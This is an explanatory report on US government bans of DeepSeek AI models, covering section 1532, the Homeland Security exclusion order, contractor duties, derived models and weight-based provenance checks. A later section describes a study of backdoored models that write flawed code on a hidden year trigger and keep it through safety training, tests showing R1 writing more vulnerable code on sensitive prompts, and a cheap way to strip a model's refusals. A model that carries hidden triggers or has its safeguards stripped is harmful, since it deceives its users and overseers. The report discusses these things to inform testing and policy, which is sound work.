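A downloaded set of weights is not obviously an "application or service". This makes no difference for agencies within the Defense Department, such as the National Security Agency, because section 1532 also applies to their systems and covers the weights. The CIA is not part of the department, so if it ran R1 offline on its own computers, whether the ban applied would depend on how broadly the Director had interpreted "application".

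### The supply-chain law behind the civilian ban

The rest of the federal government came under a ban through an older law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) traces the law to the government's ban on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Removing Kaspersky's software had required special measures, and the law created a standing procedure for similar cases.

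The procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. It can recommend that the government stop buying from a company (exclusion), take out what it has already bought (removal), or both. The company can respond before anyone decides, and can challenge an order in a federal appeals court afterwards. Three officials can issue orders, each for a different part of the government:

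- the Secretary of Homeland Security, for civilian agencies;
- the Secretary of Defense, for the Defense Department and for most national security systems;
- the Director of National Intelligence, for the intelligence agencies and for systems that hold their most restricted information.

Nobody used this power publicly until September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence issued an order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. According to the National Law Review, that order gave no reason. The DeepSeek order is much more informative because it includes a summary of the risks.

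### The Homeland Security order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek ban, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, months before the public could read it. The department published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October 2026 as document 2026-21447. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, gives its original release date as 24 July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The July date is more likely because it comes from the order's own heading, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places the order in July.

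The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also immediately remove products made by DeepSeek and its affiliates from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

The notice leaves "DeepSeek implementations" undefined, and press reports paraphrase it differently. Reuters' story, published as KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, refers to third-party services "using the Chinese AI model". Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, describes a request to remove all technology built with DeepSeek. The two descriptions cover different software. A customer-service tool that sends each question to DeepSeek uses the model every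 time it runs. A payroll program whose author wrote a few functions with DeepSeek's help was developed using DeepSeek but doesn't use the model when it runs. The order's wording is closer to Gonzalez's version, but the department is unlikely to want agencies to search for every program with a few lines of code written by DeepSeek.

The third-party wording appears in the removal instruction but, according to Bot Mutiny, not in the procurement instruction. The difference probably has little practical effect, because an agency has no reason to buy a product it would immediately have to remove.

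Agencies can ask for an exception in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". This is a deadline after the order is issued, though Johnson describes it as a duty to apply 60 days in advance. The notice does not make clear whether the 60 days ran from 24 July and ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, or run from publication and end on 19 December. Agencies must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and list any other ways to reduce the risk. CISA decides whether to grant the exception.

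Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek for their own purposes, as The Korea Times points out. The order also excludes civilian agencies' national security systems and the systems that hold the most restricted intelligence. Section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems, and section 1532 covers the Pentagon's. That leaves a small gap, because none of the three texts plainly bans DeepSeek from a national security system that belongs to a civilian department outside the intelligence community. Such a department could still block DeepSeek on its own authority, as the Commerce Department did before the order existed.

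### What contractors have to do

Contractors come under the supply-chain law through a standard clause in their contracts, numbered 52.204-30 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing. The clause has been mandatory in new solicitations and contracts since 4 December 2023, according to the National Law Review. Under it, a contractor may not provide a banned product to the government, or use one in performing the contract, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. The duties work as follows:

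1. At least once every three months, the contractor checks SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders.
2. If a new order might affect its supply chain, it makes a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything the order bans.
3. If it finds something, it reports this to the government within three business days, and within ten more it describes what it has done about the problem.
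4. It puts the same requirements into its subcontracts.

Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) sets out the first two. The second is limited, because the clause defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information already in the company's possession and states that no internal or outside audit is necessary. A contractor that has licensed a chatbot from another company would therefore search its contracts, correspondence and technical documents for any mention of DeepSeek, but would not have to compare the chatbot's weights with R1's or send the chatbot test prompts.

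This makes the clause much easier to comply with, but also weak against concealment. If the supplier removed DeepSeek's name from every file, an honest contractor could make a proper inquiry and find nothing. The agency would still have to remove the product. A contractor that wants to protect the customer as well as itself has to do more than the clause requires.

The clause's number may also vary by contract. DHS has adopted a rewritten Part 40 of the FAR that consolidates several security provisions and clauses under new numbers, such as 52.240-90. Searching for the supply-chain orders by name is therefore more reliable than searching for the old number.

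Agencies that an order doesn't name can also adopt it. After the Acronis order, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, took action of its own. Inside Government Contracts notes that the rule doesn't explicitly stop other agencies from adopting an order this way. So a contractor whose customer falls outside the DeepSeek order's scope can't safely assume that the order is irrelevant.

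### Which reasons concern the service

Governments have justified their bans mainly with concerns about what happens to users' data. Most of those concerns do not apply to a copy of the weights on an agency's own computers.

| Stated reason | Given by | Does it apply to a local copy? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek keeps users' data on servers in China | Homeland Security | No |
| Creating an account reveals personal information and may let DeepSeek track the user | Homeland Security | No |
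| Prompts may carry sensitive information to China | Homeland Security | No |
| Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to company systems | Homeland Security | Not to data, since DeepSeek holds none |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Homeland Security | No |
| The app sends some data without encryption | Virginia | No |
| Users can easily get around the model's safeguards | Virginia | Yes |
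| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Homeland Security | Yes |
| DeepSeek has links to state censorship | New York | Yes, in part |

Until agencies have removed DeepSeek, the order also advises them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls against data theft, and flag unusual activity. These steps could catch an app that sends data to China, but they would do little about an offline model that writes subtly insecure code when a hidden trigger appears.

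The malware reason combines two risks. Ordinary malware could be in a model's loading scripts but not in a safetensors file, whereas a backdoor would be in the weights themselves. The order states only that the models "may" contain such things. This is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to any model whose training an agency can't inspect, including American ones.

Censorship affects both the service and the weights. DeepSeek's own chatbot filtered some answers on politically sensitive subjects after the model had written them, and a local copy has no such filter. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 to avoid some of these subjects. The US company Perplexity had to train R1 further to get a version that would discuss them, which it released as R1 1776.

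Chinese authorities might also legally compel DeepSeek to alter a model's weights before a future release, but they can't change weights that an agency has already downloaded.

The strongest official case against the weights themselves came after the bans, in a November 2026 report by two House committees. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a company that adopts a model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. They consider AI the harder case because a model can be built into other products under a new name. This is a good argument for keeping records of where models came from, but a weaker one that the danger is the same, because a telecoms supplier usually keeps servicing its equipment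 after the sale, while DeepSeek has no access to a downloaded model.

The report also describes breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting what governments may install cannot prevent such attacks, because the victims do not need to use DeepSeek.

The reasons quoted from the Homeland Security order are about data and security. Some news reports connected the order with accusations that DeepSeek had distilled American models, and distillation may have influenced the political mood. The order dates from July, so it could not have relied on the joint advisory of 8 September, which came out more than six weeks later.

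### China's objections

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues", Bot Mutiny reports. The complaint has some merit when a rule written to stop data leaks also bans an offline model, but little when the rule keeps employees from typing government information into DeepSeek's own app. Johnson adds that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply equally to other AI companies, including American ones. DeepSeek differs from those companies in which government can demand the data.

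China had answered that point in February 2025, when its foreign ministry said it had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This doesn't address the concern, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist with state intelligence work. A demand for DeepSeek's records could therefore be legal in China, and the government could obtain the data without contradicting the ministry's statement.

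## Deciding whether a derived or renamed model is banned

A ban on DeepSeek is easy to apply to the company's own chatbot, but harder to apply to a model that another company has retrained, renamed or put inside a product. Section 1532 is relevant if the customer is the Defense Department, and the Homeland Security order if it is a civilian agency. The verdicts below are readings of the published wording, not official rulings.

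| Case | Section 1532 | Homeland Security order | Check that could establish the facts | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Clearly applies | Clearly applies | Publisher's name, network traffic | Nothing that affects the verdict |
| DeepSeek-R1's original weights on a US cloud | Clearly applies | Clearly applies | File hashes, attestation or comparison with a trusted copy | Whether the host will change the model later |
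| R1 1776, Perplexity's fine-tune of R1 | Unclear, but probably applies | Unclear, but very probably applies | Perplexity's own statements, weight comparison with R1 | How much retraining would make it someone else's AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Clearly applies | Clearly applies | File hashes, weight comparison with DeepSeek's and Meta's versions | For a renamed copy, possibly which version it came from |
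| nvidia/AceReason-Nemotron-7B | Unclear, and probably does not apply | Unclear, but very probably applies | NVIDIA's model card, weight comparison | Whether the rules follow weights through another developer |
| A vendor's product with an unnamed model | Unclear | Unclear | Supplier's written answer, files, traffic, output tests | Possibly the model itself, and any later replacement |

None of the six is clearly exempt from either rule. Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B would clearly be exempt from both, because DeepSeek had no part in making it.

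The distilled Llama model is a clear case only because DeepSeek did the last round of training and published the result under its own name. Congress can hardly have intended to exempt a model that DeepSeek itself released, although a supplier could argue that Meta developed it, since Meta did most of the training.

It is harder to decide whether the ban covers R1 1776, which Perplexity made by retraining R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that China censors. That is very little training compared with DeepSeek's. If it were enough to take a model outside section 1532, anyone could escape the ban with a few days' work. But Congress wrote "successor" and could have written "derivative" if it had meant to include other companies' versions.

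The argument for covering AceReason-Nemotron-7B under section 1532 is weaker, because Alibaba pretrained the model, DeepSeek did the supervised fine-tuning and NVIDIA did the reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek counts as the model's developer, so does Alibaba.

The Homeland Security order gives no reason to treat the two models differently. Both are third-party products whose makers started from a DeepSeek checkpoint, and the order directs agencies to remove products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording would cover NVIDIA's model even if an implementation means only a running copy of a DeepSeek model, because NVIDIA had to run one to train it.

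A defence contractor using NVIDIA's model also has to consider the Alibaba models it derives from. Law firms describe the scope of section 1532 differently. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on AI systems from any of the four covered nations, which would include Alibaba's Qwen. Freshfields describes provisions aimed mainly at one corporate family, DeepSeek and High Flyer. The statutory text that AGORA reproduces supports the narrower description, because it leaves other Chinese companies to guidance from the Secretary.

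Alibaba's legal position has also changed. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026), a purchasing memo from July, carries out a court order in a case Alibaba brought. It instructs contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company on the basis of its place on the Pentagon's list. The memo concerns a separate purchasing rule, and the Secretary could still apply section 1532 to Alibaba because the company is domiciled in China.

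### Telling DeepSeek's version from Meta's

Suppose a vendor renames DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and a checker compares it with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The two will match closely, because DeepSeek started from Meta's weights. The checker may then wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had nothing to do with the product.

A second comparison, with DeepSeek's version, doesn't settle the matter either, because every light fine-tune of Meta's model resembles both. One solution is to subtract Meta's weights first. If M, D and S are the weights of Meta's model, DeepSeek's version and the suspect, the checker calculates

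cos(S − M, D − M),

which is high if the suspect differs from Meta's model in the same way as DeepSeek's version does.

Here is an example with four weights, where M is (2, −1, 3, 1) and D is (2.1, −0.9, 2.9, 1.1):

| Suspect | Weights | Cosine with D | Cosine after subtracting M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fine-tune of Meta's model | (1.9, −0.9, 3.1, 1.1) | 0.997 | 0.00 |
| Retrained copy of DeepSeek's version | (2.12, −0.91, 2.88, 1.1) | 1.000 | 0.99 |

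The two suspect models have almost the same ordinary cosines, but the subtraction separates them completely. Real results would be less clear, because two teams that train the same model to reason may change it in partly similar ways. The checker therefore needs scores from known independent fine-tunes for comparison. Rounding errors from heavy quantisation could also hide small changes.

### Missing facts and missing definitions

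It is unclear whether the ban covers the unnamed product or NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B. The model inside the unnamed product may be known only to the vendor, so further testing or a truthful answer from the vendor could help. There is little left to test in AceReason-Nemotron-7B, because NVIDIA and the developers of the earlier models have published every step in its ancestry. Only the government or a court can say whether that ancestry brings the model under the ban.

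The two problems can also occur together. A US developer might train its own weights on answers from R1 without disclosing it. A test for the teacher model might not detect R1, especially if the developer used only R1's final answers. If it did, the agency would still have to decide whether training on DeepSeek's text counts as developing a product "using DeepSeek implementations". The phrase is broad enough to include such training. Section 1532 probably doesn't cover the model, because DeepSeek did not develop it.

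A better definition would fix part of this. A rule could cover any model whose training started from a checkpoint that DeepSeek released, or from a descendant of one, which would include both R1 1776 and NVIDIA's model. Suppliers could answer yes or no to whether a model meets that definition, and comparing weights could expose many false answers. A rule that also covered training on DeepSeek's outputs would be much harder to check, and officials would have to rely mostly on what developers chose to admit.

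### What a contractor certifies

The supply-chain clause requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into information they already have, but does not require an audit. That standard comes with the Homeland Security order, not section 1532, which Freshfields says requires diligence into the AI's origins and ownership.

Under FAR 52.204-29, the standard provision on supply-chain orders, submitting a bid also counts as a statement that the bidder has made a reasonable inquiry and, apart from what it discloses, won't supply or use anything that an order prohibits.

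Most contractors will make that statement on a supplier's word. This is lawful, but ignorance is not always a defense under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The Act covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove intent to deceive.

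On that standard, three contractors who each supply the same disguised DeepSeek model could be in quite different positions (this is a reading of the law, not legal advice):

- The first asked the supplier in writing, received a clear denial and had no reason to doubt it. Its risk is low, although it must report the model and deal with it once it learns the truth.
- The second had an email from an engineer saying that the product "runs on R1" and never asked about it. A reasonable inquiry should have found the email.
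- The third ran a catalogue search, got a strong match with a DeepSeek model and certified anyway. It would need a good explanation, such as a second test that dismissed the match.

The third case gives contractors a reason not to test models. A test result is information in the contractor's possession, so testing a model may create a duty that the contractor would not otherwise have. Agencies could reduce this problem by stating that a contractor meets its duty if it investigates a match promptly and reports what it finds.

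Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per false claim at 2025 rates. If an agency paid $2 million in 20 invoices for a product that a court considered worthless to the agency, the contractor could owe $6 million in damages and about $290,000 to $570,000 in penalties. The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay. An order for immediate removal is good evidence of that. A supplier that lied to the contractor could also be liable, because the act covers those who cause a false claim.

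Written questions that follow the wording of the bans give the contractor more protection than a general assurance that the product is "not Chinese":

1. Which models does the product run, including any it uses only for some requests?
2. Did training of any of them start from a checkpoint released by DeepSeek or a company connected with High Flyer, or from a model derived from one?
3. Did a DeepSeek model write, choose or score any of the training data?
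4. Did anyone use DeepSeek to write the product's code?
5. Will the supplier give notice before it changes a model?

The contractor should have its suppliers put the same questions to their own suppliers. After the Acronis order, the General Services Administration (GSA) told contractors to plan regular communication with subcontractors about supply-chain orders, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Individual contracts may require more. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the GSA can already use its new AI purchasing terms without waiting for formal rulemaking.

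If one agency discovers a disguised model, other agencies may learn of it. The procurement text published by the Department of Energy (2026) requires agencies to share information with the Federal Acquisition Security Council when they have reasonable grounds to believe there is a substantial supply-chain risk.

### What the House committees found at three companies

The November 2026 report by two House committees is the fullest public account of how companies use Chinese models. The inquiry examined the models' origins, data, training and possible unauthorised distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers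 the first 20 or so of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken the law.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees cite Anysphere's Composer 2 as their example of a product with an American name built on a Chinese base model.

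At DoorDash, by the company's own account, engineers had tried out or downloaded the models of six or more Chinese developers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. At that minimum, the 25 families would cost $125,000 in total, which a large company could easily overlook in its cloud bills. The count excludes any family that cost less than $5,000.

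None of that money has to go to China. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Downloading the weights is free, and the bills come from whoever supplies the computers, so an auditor searching payment records for "Alibaba" or "DeepSeek" would find nothing. The auditor would do much better to check download logs, the model names in server settings and the hashes of stored files.

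The committees report that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over a year. That figure measures interest better than use, since automated systems can download the same model many times and some users may never run the models they download. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, measures traffic. Its three most popular models in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), but OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of American business.

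DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The ease of most replacements weakens the committees' comparison with Huawei's equipment, which workers had to remove from towers. But the six-month estimate shows why an order for "immediate" removal may be unrealistic for a few deeply embedded models.

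The committees' recommendations include a group headed "Know What Is Running", which three of their 12 proposals fit best: a standard for model provenance, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Under the committees' proposal, the bill of materials would show buyers which models a product relies on and where each one came from. It would also address the spending problem, because it would list free models alongside paid ones. A supplier could still omit the parent model or name a false one, so someone would have to check a sample of the entries.

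They also want to keep Chinese-developed models out of government systems and contracts, with a few waivers, and out of the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. "Chinese-developed" raises the same question as "developed by DeepSeek". For example, Composer 2 has Chinese base weights, but Cursor says it did most of the training. A provenance standard would have to settle such cases before the wider ban took effect.

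### A plan for public disclosure

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, which would make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters in November 2026 that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. According to the story, as carried by AsiaOne, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

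Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, welcomed the plan and said risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Airbnb responded that its AI activity runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones, through approved US providers. China's embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

Disclosure would work best for companies like Airbnb, which know what models they run, and less well for companies that buy a product without knowing which model is inside it. The plan would also need a rule for derived models. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it uses a Qwen model it has "substantially retrained". A reader might reasonably want that model on a public list, but the company might regard it as its own.

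A bare list could also mislead, because it would not distinguish a company that sends customer data to a server in China from one that runs an offline copy to sort restaurant menus. Adding the host, base model and purpose would take a few more lines and give customers information they could act on.

### Rules by origin and rules by risk

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, argue that a renamed model keeps the original's behaviour without showing its source. They compare AI with telecoms equipment and drones from the Chinese company DJI, and say that equipment is far easier to locate than a model's derivatives. Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 support their point about disclosure, because neither developer named its base model at launch.

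Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and VAIL, argue that a publisher's country is a poor proxy for the risks officials want to control. They match different kinds of evidence to four policy aims. The last column shows how their scheme applies to NVIDIA's model running on an agency's own servers.

| Policy aim | Evidence that bears on it | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent remote access, data leaks or interruption | Hosting, monitoring data, update rights, ownership | DeepSeek and Alibaba have no access if the agency controls the system |
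| Keep out inherited flaws or behaviour | Weight lineage, data, teacher models, file inspection, behavioural tests | It descends from both companies' models, so it needs testing |
| Reduce dependence on a supplier | Critical upstream models, infrastructure, licences, ease of replacement | The agency can keep its copy but may need another base for later versions |
| Apply sanctions or buying preferences | Company ownership and jurisdiction | NVIDIA is American; the rule must say whether ancestors count |

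Cisco and VAIL both make tools for tracing models, so they have a commercial interest in rules that require technical evidence. The distinction is still sound, and the House committees accept part of it. According to IANS, they acknowledged that a model hosted in the US is much less likely to send users' data directly to China.

A model published by an American company can be built on Chinese weights. AsiaOne's article lists NVIDIA's Nemotron family among the American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models, but more than half of the Nemotron models in the Cisco and VAIL study started from Qwen weights. A company that replaced Qwen with one of those models would comply with a rule based on the publisher's country while still running a model derived from Alibaba's weights.

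One large advantage of rules based on origin is that an official can look up a publisher in a minute. Testing a model for hidden behaviour takes much longer and can't prove that there is none. Excluding a whole lineage from a weapons system may be sensible because nobody can rule out a backdoor. The same caution makes less sense for an offline tool that summarises support calls, where a bad answer does little harm and staff can correct it.

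### Whether censorship and flaws survive retraining

The chairmen's argument depends partly on how much of a model's behaviour its derivatives keep. The best direct evidence on censorship comes from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), which tested the 70-billion-weight versions of two models in the opening table. To find the subjects a model avoids, Rager, Wendler and colleagues wrote the start of its answer and let it continue with a list of topics. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model showed signs of Chinese censorship, although its base weights came from Meta. Perplexity's retrained version resisted the censorship at full precision, but a quantised copy again refused in line with the Chinese government's positions.

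DeepSeek's training introduced censorship into Meta's weights, Perplexity largely removed it, and quantisation brought some of it back. A test of Perplexity's original would have missed the censorship that returned. This is only one study of one model family, but it is a good reason to test the exact file that an agency will run.

Hidden triggers may be harder to remove. Chang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others, who trained models to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for bad behaviour and train against it. The experiment shows that such a backdoor could persist, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek put one in its models.

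Other trained behaviour is cheap to remove. The House report says that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. This is compatible with the backdoor experiment, because a developer who knows which refusals to remove can train against them directly, but can't do the same for a trigger nobody has found.

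Flaws can also appear without deliberate sabotage. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. In a 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike, R1 produced seriously vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned no such subject. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt placed an industrial control system in Tibet.

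A checker can run the same kind of test on a derivative by giving it coding tasks with and without the sensitive detail, then counting the answers in each group that contain vulnerable code. The checker would need about 410 answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike found, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Running the parent model on the same tasks would show whether retraining had reduced the effect. A good result would not rule out triggers that the test did not include.

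### Enforcing a ban on weights that anyone can download

A ban on downloadable weights would be hard to enforce. No government can recall the copies, DeepSeek receives no report when somebody runs R1, and a developer can rename a derivative in seconds. The chairmen themselves argue that derivatives are hard to trace. Even federal use has been inconsistent. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

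Congress is also considering measures that do not depend on finding every copy. One bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). Fewer companies would have a reason to hide a Chinese model if a good American one were available at a similar price. The House committees also recommended an American open-weight programme.

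Supporters of a ban can reply that procurement rules have never depended on inspecting everything. Agencies can require suppliers to declare their models, and can then check a sample and punish false statements. This works better for federal contracts than it would for the whole economy, because a contractor has signed a declaration and has government income to lose.

Insiders may also catch violations that fingerprinting misses. The engineers who trained a model know which checkpoint they started from, even if they renamed everything in its files. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. In the $6 million example, someone who kept a copy of the original training command would receive at least $900,000.
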